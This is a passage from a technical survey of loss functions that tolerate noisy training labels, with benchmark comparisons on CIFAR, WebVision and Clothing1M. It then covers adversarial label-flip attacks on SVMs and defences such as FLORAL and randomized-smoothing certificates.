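When ρ is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of R is positive, so the classifier with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk. At this limit, the right label is no more common than any wrong one. The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

A learner still needs a lot of data when the noise rate is near the limit. With ten classes and 80% noise, the factor is 1/9, so a nine-percentage-point difference in clean error shrinks to one point on the noisy labels. Detecting that smaller difference takes roughly 81 times as many examples as with clean labels.

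For class-conditional noise, Ghosh and colleagues need three further assumptions:

- No single value of the loss is negative or exceeds C/(K − 1).
- Some classifier in the family has a clean risk of exactly zero.
- For every true class, the right label is more common than any single wrong label.

Relabelling 40% of trucks as cars satisfies the last condition because 60% keep the right label, but relabelling 60% violates it. The zero-risk condition is the hardest to meet, since it rules out any ambiguous image. Ghosh and colleagues call it restrictive and rely on experiments to show that symmetric losses work without it.

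### Mean absolute error

The main example of a symmetric loss is mean absolute error (MAE). If the network gives probability p to the recorded label, the absolute differences between its predicted probabilities and a list with 1 for that label and 0 elsewhere add up to 2 − 2p. Many later papers drop the factor of 2 and use 1 − p, which always sums to K − 1 over the K possible labels. For cross-entropy, −log p, this sum has no upper limit. For squared error, it is bounded but not constant.

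Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on images and news articles with 60% uniform noise, and separately with randomly drawn class-conditional noise that met their third condition. The accuracies are averages over six runs, measured on clean test labels.

| Data set and noise | Cross-entropy | Squared error | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, uniform | 58.9% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| MNIST, class-conditional | 57.8% | 85.1% | 97.1% |
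| CIFAR-10, uniform | 30.8% | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10, class-conditional | 49.0% | 62.5% | 61.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups, uniform | 64.4% | 63.5% | 73.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups, class-conditional | 56.3% | 55.2% | 67.7% |

MAE was far more robust than cross-entropy in every case, but Ghosh and colleagues warned that it trains slowly. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each label a probability p of about 0.01. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to p is 1/p in size, or about 100, while the slope of MAE is 1. Multiplying each slope by p(1 − p) gives the slope with respect to the score that produces the probability. The table shows the results for both losses and for generalised cross-entropy, a compromise introduced in 2018, with its parameter q set to 0.7.

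| Probability of the recorded label | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.008 | 0.039 | 0.180 | 0.308 | 0.093 |
| MAE | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.090 |

If an example is mislabeled but the network is already confident in the true class and gives the wrong label a probability of 0.001, MAE hardly pushes the network towards that label. But at the start of training the network gives every label a low probability, so MAE pushes only weakly towards correct labels too. With ten classes, its push starts at a tenth of cross-entropy's, and with 100 classes at a hundredth. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' experiments with 40% uniform noise, MAE reached 84.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 7.3% on CIFAR-100, where it stayed below 17% even with clean labels.

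### Blends of cross-entropy and MAE

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) wanted a loss that trains faster than MAE and resists noise better than cross-entropy. Their generalised cross-entropy (GCE) is

(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalized cross-entropy equals MAE at q = 1 and approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0. If p is the predicted probability of the labeled class, the magnitude of the loss's slope with respect to p is p^(q−1), which is about 4 at p = 0.01 and q = 0.7.

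Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), adds the two losses instead. It combines ordinary cross-entropy with a "reverse" version that exchanges the roles of prediction and label. The reverse version contains the logarithm of 0, which they replace with a negative constant −A, so it reduces to A(1 − p), a multiple of MAE. The whole loss is

−α·log p + β·A·(1 − p).

Despite its name, symmetric cross-entropy is not symmetric in the sense of the theorem, because its cross-entropy part does not have a constant sum over the classes. Taylor cross-entropy (2021) is another blend of cross-entropy and MAE. It keeps only the early terms of the series −log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …, whose first term is MAE.

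*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that these blends share a weakness. The slope of GCE or SCE with respect to p grows without limit as p approaches 0, so training still gives too much weight to improbable labels, which are the most likely to be wrong. The criticism applies more strongly to SCE. GCE's slope with respect to the score still falls to zero, though more slowly than MAE's, whereas SCE keeps a fixed share of cross-entropy's slope however improbable the label. With 60% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, Hu and Ma report accuracies of 46.1% for GCE, 22.5% for SCE and 23.0% for plain cross-entropy.

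### Normalised and active-passive losses

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found a way to make any positive loss exactly symmetric, which is to divide it by the sum of its values over all labels. For cross-entropy this gives normalised cross-entropy (NCE),

log p_y / Σₖ log pₖ,

where y is the recorded label. The K values always sum to 1. Unfortunately, NCE underfits badly. With 20% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues report 25.4% accuracy for NCE and 55.7% for cross-entropy.

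One possible reason, judging by the formula, is that the optimiser can reduce NCE by making an already unlikely class even less likely. Suppose there are three classes, and the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. NCE is then 0.20. If the other two probabilities change to 0.499 and 0.001, NCE falls to 0.08, even though the recorded label is no more probable and now barely leads.

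To address this, Ma and colleagues added a second symmetric loss. They call a loss "active" if it acts directly only on the recorded label, and "passive" if it also explicitly reduces the probabilities of the other classes. NCE is active and reverse cross-entropy (RCE) is passive. A weighted sum of the two is still symmetric, and it raised accuracy in the same CIFAR-100 test to 64.6%.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the passive part, which was a multiple of MAE and so still trained slowly. Their normalised negative cross-entropy is

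1 − (A + log p_y) / Σₖ (A + log pₖ),

where −A is the logarithm of the smallest probability allowed. It is also symmetric. Together with NCE it forms the active negative loss (ANL), which reached 67.1% in that test.

*L_DMI* (2019) presents a loss computed over many examples at once instead of one. The loss is provably robust to any noise that does not depend on the individual input, and it does not require knowing the transition matrix T. The learner builds a table of how often each predicted class occurs with each recorded label, and minimises the negative logarithm of the absolute value of its determinant. Class-conditional noise multiplies that determinant by the determinant of T, so it only adds a constant to the loss. This argument fails if T is singular. Swapping two predicted classes leaves the absolute value unchanged, so the loss alone cannot determine which class is which.

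### Asymmetric and variation-bounded losses

Symmetry is sufficient for noise tolerance but stricter than necessary. At a given input, let w_k be the probability that the recorded label is k, and suppose that one class t has the highest. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) call a loss asymmetric if the weighted average of its values, with these weights, is lowest when the network puts all its probability on t. A learner with unlimited data and a flexible enough model then predicts the most common label at every input, which is the true one as long as correct labels are in the lead. One of their losses, asymmetric generalised cross-entropy (AGCE), shifts the probability in GCE by a constant a:

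((1 + a)^q − (p + a)^q)/q.

Let s(p) be the steepness of the loss at probability p, and suppose the network gives class t probability 1. Moving a small amount of probability δ from class t to class i adds w_t·s(1)·δ to the average loss and removes w_i·s(0)·δ, so it lowers the average loss only if s(0)/s(1) is greater than w_t/w_i. For cross-entropy and GCE with q below 1, s(0) is infinite, so the move always lowers the loss. The shift makes s(0) finite, so this is no longer guaranteed.

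Wang and colleagues turn this into a design rule. They define a loss's variation ratio as its greatest steepness divided by its least, which is 1 for MAE and infinite for cross-entropy. They prove that a loss is asymmetric if this ratio is at most w_t/w_i for every wrong class i. With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, the right label has a probability of 0.2 and each wrong one 0.089, so the ratio may be as high as 2.25. If 40% of a class gets one particular wrong label, the limit falls to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. They offer three losses that meet such limits:

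- Variation cross-entropy (VCE), −log(p + a), has a ratio of (1 + a)/a. It meets the limit of 2.25 if a is at least 0.8, and the limit of 1.5 if a is at least 2.
- The variation exponential loss, a^(−p), has a ratio of a.
- The variation square log, (log(ap + 1) − log 2)²/a, has a ratio that shrinks towards 1 as a goes to 0.

The rule is more novel than the losses. Apart from a constant, VCE is the limit of AGCE as q goes to 0, and the exponential loss is one of Zhou and colleagues' losses written differently. Under the rule, the safe range for a again depends on how common the wrong labels are. Wang and colleagues advise a moderate ratio, since a very small one makes the loss nearly as hard to train with as MAE.

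Epsilon-softmax (2024) changes the network's output instead of the loss. It adds a constant m to the largest probability and divides all the probabilities by 1 + m, which moves the output towards a one-hot vector (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere). For one-hot outputs, a loss that treats all classes alike has the same sum over labels whichever class has the 1, so moving the output close to one-hot makes the loss approximately symmetric. The paper combines this method with MAE.

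### Subtracting the average loss

Dividing by the sum over all labels is one way to make a loss symmetric. Lemire Paquin and colleagues subtract the mean instead:

symmetrised loss = L(y) − (1/K)·Σₖ L(k).

The values for the K labels now sum to zero. Every loss provably splits in this way into a symmetric part and a part that is the same for every label, and the split is unique up to constants.

Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0. The cross-entropy losses for the three possible labels are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, with a mean of 1.41, so the symmetrised values are −1, 0 and 1. In general, symmetrised cross-entropy is the average of all the scores minus the score of the recorded label. This is a straight line in the scores, the many-class version of the unhinged loss. Symmetrising squared error gives MAE, and symmetrising GCE gives the loss they call SGCE:

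(1/q)·((1/K)·Σₖ pₖ^q − p_y^q).

SGCE approaches the unhinged loss as q approaches 0 and equals MAE at q = 1. It is symmetric for every q in between, unlike the losses that interpolate between cross-entropy and MAE.

Their other loss, α-MAE, mixes the same two ends directly:

(1 − α)·(average score − score of the recorded label) + α·K·(1 − p_y).

The factor K compensates for MAE's small gradients at the start of training. One can also read α as the amount of curvature, which is zero at α = 0 and equal to MAE's at α = 1. Tuning with the main training schedule gave α = 2 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The unhinged part then has weight −1, so the tuned loss has twice MAE's curvature instead of falling between the two losses.

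The unhinged part has no lower limit, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues keep the scores from growing. They either divide the vector of scores by its norm or apply batch normalisation, which rescales each score using its mean and spread over a batch of examples.

α-MAE largely cured MAE's underfitting. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-100, it reached 65.9% accuracy, compared with 7.3% for MAE and 61.8% for ANL. On 40% class-conditional noise it reached only 42.0%, less than the 45.5% of ordinary cross-entropy.

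### Why losses with proofs still overfit

Hu and Ma saw test accuracy stall or fall late in training with two losses, GCE and a sum of NCE and the asymmetric unhinged loss (AUL) of Zhou and colleagues. The NCE + AUL result is more surprising because, according to the theory of asymmetric losses, it should have tolerated label noise. With 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class changed to a similar class, its final test accuracy was 38.8%, below the 41.8% of ordinary cross-entropy.

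The theorems do not rule this out, because they concern the expected loss, not the average over a finite training set. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong. A network that assigns probability 1 to the true class of every image has an average MAE of 0.4 on the training set, while one that has memorised every recorded label has an average of 0, so minimising the training loss should favour memorisation. The same holds for any loss that is lowest when the recorded label has probability 1, whether or not its values over all labels have a constant sum.

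Ghosh and colleagues' theorem for finite samples assumes a finite VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Its error bound is useful only when the sample is much larger than the VC dimension. A network that can fit random labels on its whole training set appears to have a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so the bound is not useful for it.

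As with two classes, cross-entropy would also resist wrong labels given unlimited data and a fully flexible network, as long as correct labels are the most common. The proofs therefore can't explain why MAE does so much better than cross-entropy in practice. A better explanation, from the table of pushes, is that once the network is confident in the true class, MAE moves it towards a wrong label about a thousandth as fast as cross-entropy does, so the network takes much longer to memorise the errors. Training for longer, or using a loss that makes the network learn faster, reduces this protection. Networks trained using forward correction with the true transition matrix end up memorising the errors for much the same reason.

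### Comparing the recorded label with each other class

Hu and Ma suspect that mislabelled images of one class share the features that a network overfits. If the network learns to call some cats "dogs", the probability of a third, irrelevant class may rise too. They designed a loss that penalises this rise and combined it with a more conventional loss. Both losses start from a function of a single probability.

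The conventional part, "target separation", takes a decreasing function h and computes

h(p_y) − a·(sum of h(pₖ) over the other classes).

With a = 1/(K − 1) this is symmetric, whatever h is. It is also K/(K − 1) times the symmetrised loss of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, so the two 2026 papers arrived at the same construction. Smaller values of a give a partial correction. In the average over recorded labels, the subtraction replaces each class's weight w by w − a(1 − w), which exaggerates the lead of the most common label. With ten classes, 80% uniform noise and a = 1/30, the ratio of the weights rises from 2.25 to 2.96, so the function h may be correspondingly steeper at low probabilities. (Hu and Ma print the limit as 234/70, or 3.34, but their own inequality gives 234/79.)

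The other part, "binary reduction", compares the recorded label with each other class in turn. For class k it computes the share p_y/(p_y + pₖ), applies a two-class loss to that share, and averages the results over the K − 1 other classes. If the two-class loss is symmetric, so is the average. Suppose a wrong recorded label has a probability of 0.02 and an irrelevant class has 0.001, so the label's share is 0.95. If the irrelevant class rises to 0.02, the share falls to 0.5 and the loss goes up, whereas MAE would not change because p_y is the same. Raising the wrong label's probability therefore does little to reduce the loss if the probabilities of irrelevant classes rise with it.

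Hu and Ma specify the slope of the base function instead of the function, because their conditions for noise tolerance concern slopes. A bell-shaped exponential slope gives the loss BEF, and a quadratic slope gives BQF. In tests on data with human labelling errors, mixtures of the two parts generally did better than either part alone. On CIFAR-100, target separation alone did poorly throughout training. Memorising every label still minimises both parts, so binary reduction can only make memorisation slower or less likely.

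### Results on artificial and human errors

The table compares the losses on clean test images. "Uniform" means 60% uniform noise, and "similar" means changing 40% of the labels in the affected classes to a similar class. The human labels come from CIFAR-100N and from the version of CIFAR-10N that keeps a wrong label if any of three annotators gave one. About 40% of the labels in each are wrong. The last two rows come from Wang and colleagues and Lemire Paquin and colleagues, and the others from Hu and Ma. All three groups used the same types of network and averaged three runs.

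| Loss | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, similar | CIFAR-100, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.8% | 73.6% | 61.8% | 23.0% | 41.8% | 49.7% |
| GCE | 68.2% | 72.8% | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| SCE | 61.1% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 22.5% | 41.6% | 48.5% |
| NCE + RCE | 79.6% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 47.0% | 42.1% | 55.1% |
| NCE + AGCE | 79.7% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 47.7% | 44.4% | 55.7% |
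| ANL | 81.2% | 77.9% | 80.3% | 52.0% | 45.5% | 56.8% |
| Epsilon-softmax + MAE | 79.8% | 77.3% | – | 49.2% | 51.0% | – |
| BQF | 82.7% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 57.0% | 60.3% | 59.8% |
| NCE + VCE | 82.3% | 79.2% | 81.3% | 57.6% | 51.2% | 57.4% |
| α-MAE | 81.8% | 77.0% | 81.3% | 56.4% | 42.0% | 59.4% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from GCE for uniform noise and human errors, and from the active-passive losses of 2020 for confusions of similar classes. Work over the next six years added two or three points. Progress was larger on CIFAR-100, especially for noise that confuses similar classes, where GCE, SCE and NCE + RCE did no better than cross-entropy. Only part of BQF's lead there is due to the ideas of 2026, since a joint asymmetric loss from 2025, which puts an asymmetric squared error in the passive role, had already reached 56.7% in Hu and Ma's tests.

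These losses handle human labelling errors less well than uniform noise at the same rate. With 40% uniform noise, BQF beats cross-entropy by 29.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 24.6 points on CIFAR-100, but with human labels the leads shrink to 19.9 and 10.1 points. Cross-entropy does better with human errors than with uniform ones, while BQF does worse. People tend to confuse particular classes and mislabel particular images, so their errors have a pattern that a network can learn. Artificial tests that spread errors evenly over the classes are therefore too favourable to robust losses.

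The losses rank similarly under synthetic label noise that depends on the image. At a 60% noise rate on CIFAR-100, Hu and Ma report 24.7% for cross-entropy, 41.3% for NCE + RCE and 54.7% for BEF.

### How much depends on the training settings

These comparisons are sensitive to choices unrelated to the loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each loss, using a tenth of the training data and 80% uniform noise, and kept those settings for all other noise rates. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, their cross-entropy baseline reached 69.7% accuracy, while Hu and Ma's reached 58.1%.

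The learning rate, the size of the optimiser's steps, matters even more. Most papers lower it gradually along a cosine curve. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also tried keeping it constant for 95% of training and then dividing it by ten, and they retuned the other settings for this schedule. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100.

| Loss | 60% uniform, cosine | 60% uniform, late drop | 40% similar, cosine | 40% similar, late drop |
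|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.0% | 35.6% | 45.5% | 49.1% |
| GCE | 46.3% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.0% |
| ANL | 51.5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 52.0% |
| Unhinged | 44.5% | 58.3% | 42.6% | 64.8% |
| SGCE | 50.3% | 59.7% | 41.1% | 50.9% |
| α-MAE | 56.4% | 57.7% | 42.0% | 65.0% |

With the late drop in learning rate, GCE (2018) does better on uniform noise than any loss in the earlier table. The unhinged loss and α-MAE gain more than 22 points when labels are flipped between similar classes. A large learning rate probably keeps the network from fitting individual images, whereas the cosine schedule gives it many more epochs of small steps in which to memorise them.

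Tuning to the type of noise also helps. Hu and Ma used largely shared settings for BEF and BQF in their main comparison. When they tuned BEF for 40% class-conditional noise on CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 80.7% to 84.0%, a bigger gain than those reported for many new losses over their predecessors. A user who doesn't know what kind of errors the labels contain can't count on this gain.

The same problem affects results on WebVision, a set of web photographs with labels derived from searches. All three groups used its first 50 classes.

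| Loss | Baselines from Ye and colleagues | Hu and Ma's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.2% | 65.5% |
| GCE | 59.4% | 69.9% |
| NCE + RCE | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| NCE + AGCE | 63.9% | 67.7% |

GCE is worse than cross-entropy in one column and 4.4 points better in the other. Wang and colleagues took their baselines from the left-hand column and reported 69.7% for VCE. That is more than ten points above the GCE baseline they used, but slightly below Hu and Ma's figure for GCE. Lemire Paquin and colleagues list the same baselines and report 74.0% for SGCE, which they trained with the late drop in learning rate. Hu and Ma's own best result, 72.2% for BEF, is 2.2 points above GCE in the same set of runs.

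The choice of loss makes little difference on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs. Hu and Ma report accuracies from 68.0% for cross-entropy to 70.0% for BEF, and Wang and colleagues report accuracies from 68.1% to 70.1%. DivideMix, which separates suspect labels from trusted ones, had already reached 74.8%.

A bounded loss can also replace cross-entropy inside such a method. Wang and colleagues used VCE in DivideMix and raised its accuracy from 92.6% to 93.7% on the worst CIFAR-10 human labels, and from 71.1% to 71.9% on CIFAR-100N. They report accuracy at the best epoch for these runs but at the last epoch for the losses used alone, which somewhat favors DivideMix. Even so, DivideMix with ordinary cross-entropy is more than ten points more accurate than every loss in the table of human errors.

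## Flips chosen by an attacker: guarantees, adversarial training and certificates, 2012 to 2026

The guarantees for symmetric, corrected and weighted losses rely on random errors cancelling out, but an attacker can choose flips that all push the classifier in the same direction.

The unhinged classifier, whose weights are the average of y·x, provably tolerates uniform label noise at any rate below 1/2, but flips chosen by an attacker can still make it fail. In one example, half the positive training examples lie at (1, 3) and half at (1, −3), with the negative examples at the mirror images (−1, −3) and (−1, 3). With clean labels, the classifier gets the weights (1, 0) and classifies everything correctly. Flipping 10% of the labels at random shrinks the weights to (0.8, 0) on average, which changes no prediction. If an attacker flips 10% of the labels, all on examples at (1, 3) and (−1, −3),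 the weights become (0.8, −0.6). The score of (1, 3) is then 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, and the classifier gets half of all inputs wrong.

Bounds for instance-dependent noise don't help much either. The bound from Ghosh and colleagues divides by 1 − 2ρ_max, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate at any input. An attacker who flips the label on every copy of one input makes that rate 1, so the bound no longer applies.

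### How much more damage chosen flips do

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, describe the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker looks for the set of flips, within a budget, that gives the trained classifier the highest loss on test data. The inner problem is training, because each set of flips produces a different classifier. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels to flip among 300 examples, and an exhaustive search for the best choice hadn't finished after a month on a 12-core workstation. Their attack, alfa, therefore solves an easier approximate problem, which took about three seconds for 300 examples.

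They measured how many labels an attacker must flip to raise an SVM's test error to 50%, the error rate of random guessing. The table gives averages over their ten data sets, with 200 training examples each.

| Which labels flip | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Nearest to the boundary | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| Farthest from the boundary | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| Chosen by alfa | 27.3% | 11.0% |

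Flipping the farthest labels works as well as the optimised attack against a linear SVM. An SVM with an RBF kernel is easier to attack, and optimising the flips matters more. Xiao and colleagues suggest that examples are sparser in the RBF kernel's feature space, so each flip moves the boundary further. However, some of these SVMs were weak to begin with. On the covtype data, alfa had to flip only 2.2% of the labels, but even random flipping needed only 6.6%.

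Flips near the decision boundary do the least harm. Menon and colleagues expect people to mislabel mostly inputs that are hard to classify. If that is right, human errors are much less harmful than an attacker's flips at the same rate.

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* adds two attacks, one of which builds up groups of flips that do more damage together. On a synthetic problem with a curved boundary, flipping 10% of the labels raised an RBF SVM's error from 2.5% to 21.75%. On five public data sets with 20% of the labels flipped, the optimised attacks brought the error close to 50%, while random, nearest and farthest flips barely raised it to 30%. Changing only labels can distort a flexible boundary even when the kernel has bounded values, as the RBF kernel does. Earlier theory had recommended such kernels for robustness to altered training data, but that advice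 suits attacks that move inputs.

These attackers had complete knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm, so the results show what is possible rather than what is typical. Xiao and colleagues report that an SVM with the 2011 kernel correction resisted random noise, but that alfa still degraded it badly.

### An error that no learner can avoid

Some damage is unavoidable whatever the algorithm. Suppose that 10% of the training examples are copies of the same scanned page, which is either a letter or a memo, and an attacker can flip 5% of all labels. The attacker flips the labels on half the copies, so half are labeled "letter" and half "memo" whichever the page truly is. The training set is the same in both cases, so a learner must give the same answer in both, and in one of them it misclassifies 10% of inputs.

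In general, an attacker who controls a share η of the labels can force an error of 2η, the lower bound that *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* quotes for adversarial noise. A learner that labels the disputed page by coin toss lowers its expected error to η, but no further. If the disputed inputs are all different, a learner can follow one explanation on half of them and the other on the rest. Its errors under the two explanations still add up to at least 2η, so one of them is at least η.

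More data doesn't help if the attacker's budget grows with it. Random noise at 5% would leave about 95% of the copies with the right label, so a majority vote would recover it. Against the attacker, the learner needs information from outside the training labels, such as one copy of the page that someone trustworthy has checked.

### Nonconvex descent for linear classifiers

When an attacker flips a share η of the labels, some error proportional to η is unavoidable, so the best possible guarantee is an error of a constant times η. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, prove such a guarantee for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. They use opt to denote the lowest error that any such classifier has on the corrupted labels. If the clean classes are linearly separable, opt is at most η.

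Without assumptions about the inputs, doing even slightly better than guessing is computationally intractable in this setting. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore require "well-behaved" inputs, with mean zero and the same variance in every direction. In every two-dimensional projection, the density must be at least 1/U within distance R of the origin and must stay below a limit that falls with distance. The upper limit keeps the inputs from concentrating on a few points or lying too often at extreme distances. Gaussian distributions meet these conditions, as do some distributions whose tails shrink only polynomially, but Long and Servedio's four points do not.

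The loss is the sigmoid,

1/(1 + e^(z/σ)), with the weight vector held at length 1.

Fixing the length of the weight vector prevents the learner from changing the loss by scaling up the weights. For each example in turn, the learner takes a gradient descent step on its loss and rescales the weights to length 1. It then uses fresh examples to pick the best weight vector it has visited.

Minimizing a nonconvex loss usually risks ending in a bad local minimum. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for a suitable σ, the slope of the expected loss is clearly different from zero unless the weights point close to the best direction or its opposite. A descent method can therefore get stuck only near those two directions, and checking the error rules out the opposite one.

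The sigmoid is steep only within about σ of the boundary, so nearly all the influence comes from examples in that band. If the band is too narrow, the attacker can flip every label in it, but a band that is too wide makes the learned boundary less precise. The right σ is proportional to opt, which is unknown, so the algorithm searches over a grid of values. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about d/ε⁴ examples in d dimensions are enough to keep the error below C·opt + ε, for some constant C, with 99% probability.

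No convex loss can match this. Even for Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues construct a single pattern of flips, mostly far from the origin, that defeats every convex loss that never rises with the margin. An example's pull on the weights is the slope of the loss times the input, and a convex loss is at least as steep for a badly misclassified example as for any other. Flipped examples far from the origin therefore pull hard enough to keep the minimum away from the best direction.

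The theorem covers the unhinged loss and the corrected logistic loss, which Long and Servedio's result does not apply to. Adding a penalty on the length of the weight vector doesn't help, because the penalty acts only along the vector, while flipped labels on distant points change its direction.

The error of a convex loss becomes a larger multiple of opt as opt shrinks. The table gives the theorem's growth terms without their constant factors. Log-concave distributions can have exponential tails, and the heavy-tailed column is for two-dimensional densities that fall off as the inverse fifth power of distance.

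| opt | Gaussian inputs | Log-concave inputs | Heavy-tailed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.0 | 9.2 | 21.5 |

For Gaussian inputs the disadvantage of convex losses grows very slowly, but for heavy-tailed inputs it becomes serious.

Even with the most favourable R and U, the proof bounds the sigmoid loss's error on Gaussian inputs only by about two billion times opt. The lower bound for convex losses is also loose. At opt = 1%, it guarantees only that a convex loss disagrees with the best classifier on about 0.035% of inputs. The theorems describe how errors scale as the noise becomes very small, so they do not show that the sigmoid loss beats the hinge at a realistic noise rate, such as 5% of labels flipped.

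### FLORAL: flipping labels during training

Bal and colleagues take a more practical approach with FLORAL, which simulates an attacker while it trains an SVM. The simulated attacker flips the labels with the most influence on the current classifier, and the SVM adjusts to the altered labels. Using αᵢ for the influence of example i, as in the dual form of the SVM, the problem is

minimise over α:  ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼỹᵢỹⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ,

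subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢỹᵢ = 0,

where ỹ is the list of recorded labels after the attacker has flipped the k labels with the largest αᵢ.

This is a Stackelberg game, in which the SVM first commits to its influences and the attacker then chooses the flips. The attacker maximises the total influence of the flipped examples, not the SVM's loss, so the two objectives are not exact opposites. Bal and colleagues argue that an attacker who maximised the hinge loss would choose the points farthest from the boundary, which are easy to spot and do less harm. Xiao and colleagues' results support this for the RBF kernel but not for linear SVMs.

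Each round of training has four steps:

1. List the B examples with the largest influences, and flip the labels of k of them at random. The experiments use B = 2k.
2. Compute the slope of the objective for each αᵢ. Apart from the constant b, this is the example's margin under the altered labels minus 1.
3. Move every αᵢ a small step against its slope, so that influence rises for examples with margins below 1 and falls for the others.
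4. Replace the result by the nearest α that satisfies the constraints. This means subtracting μỹᵢ from each αᵢ and clipping the result to the range from 0 to C, with μ chosen to make Σᵢ αᵢỹᵢ zero.

With B = 2k, each listed example has an even chance of a flip in any round, so its label carries no information on average while it stays on the list. Misclassified examples have large influences, so the list will tend to include examples whose labels a real attacker has flipped. It will also include correctly labelled examples near the boundary. Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL reversed 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels on their synthetic Moon data.

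They also prove that training converges to an equilibrium of the game if it starts close enough to that equilibrium and takes small enough steps. The proof assumes no ties in influence at the attacker's cut-off, but ties are common in a soft-margin SVM because every example with a margin below 1 has the same influence, C. The theorem does not cover the classifier's error rate at the equilibrium.

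### How FLORAL performed

The table gives accuracies on the Moon dataset at the end of training, when the flipped labels belong to examples far from the boundary of a linear classifier. Curie uses clustering to filter out suspect examples. The last column is for a method that relabels examples to agree with their nearest neighbours.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary SVM | FLORAL | Curie | Relabelling |
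|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.7% | 96.6% | 90.3% | 88.1% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 89.4% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 91.7% | 85.8% | 82.3% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 86.5% | 76.3% | 77.1% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 76.8% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

FLORAL beats the ordinary SVM by more than nine points when 15% or 20% of labels are flipped. Part of this lead may come from tuning, since Bal and colleagues tried several attacker budgets for FLORAL and reported the best result. They also gave the other defences an advantage by supplying the true share of flipped labels.

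They repeated the comparison with other attacks and data. Across 25 combinations of attack, data set and flip rate, using the main kernel settings, FLORAL's final accuracy was higher than the ordinary SVM's in 23, equal in one and lower in one. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with alfa-tilt flipping 25% of the labels, FLORAL reached 78.8% and the ordinary SVM 71.3%. FLORAL didn't always beat the data-cleaning methods. With alfa flipping 10% of the Moon labels, relabelling reached 95.4% and FLORAL 90.2%.

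FLORAL's gains on film reviews were small. With 40% of the labels flipped, it reached 86.4%, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary SVM and 77.2% for the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the flipped labels. The comparison with RoBERTa makes FLORAL look better than it is, because both SVMs used features from a copy of RoBERTa trained on clean labels. Those features account for nearly all of the nine-point gap.

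None of these attacks was designed against FLORAL. Alfa and alfa-tilt search for flips that hurt an ordinary SVM, and an attacker who knew the defender was using FLORAL might find more harmful ones. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL's effectiveness may vary under other attacks.

### Certificates from random relabelling

A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every possible set of up to k flips. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) obtains certificates by adding label noise. Conceptually, the learner makes many copies of the training set, flips each label in each copy with probability q, trains a classifier on every copy, and outputs the class that most of the classifiers predict.

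Suppose q = 0.4 and 70% of the classifiers call an input positive. Then an attacker can't change the prediction by flipping one label. Any given label keeps its recorded value in 60% of the copies and has the opposite value in 40%. In the worst case, all the classifiers in the first group and a quarter of those in the second vote positive, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Flipping the recorded label swaps the sizes of the two groups, so the positive share falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, which is still a majority.

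The same reasoning works for more flips. The table gives the share of votes that the winning class must exceed.

| Flips to withstand | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 94.4% | 99.4% | 99.93% | 99.99% |
| q = 0.4 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 74.7% | 79.6% |

With a higher q, the same share of votes guarantees resistance to more flips, but the classifiers learn from much noisier labels and agree less often. Even at q = 0.4, withstanding 25 flips requires about 98% of the votes.

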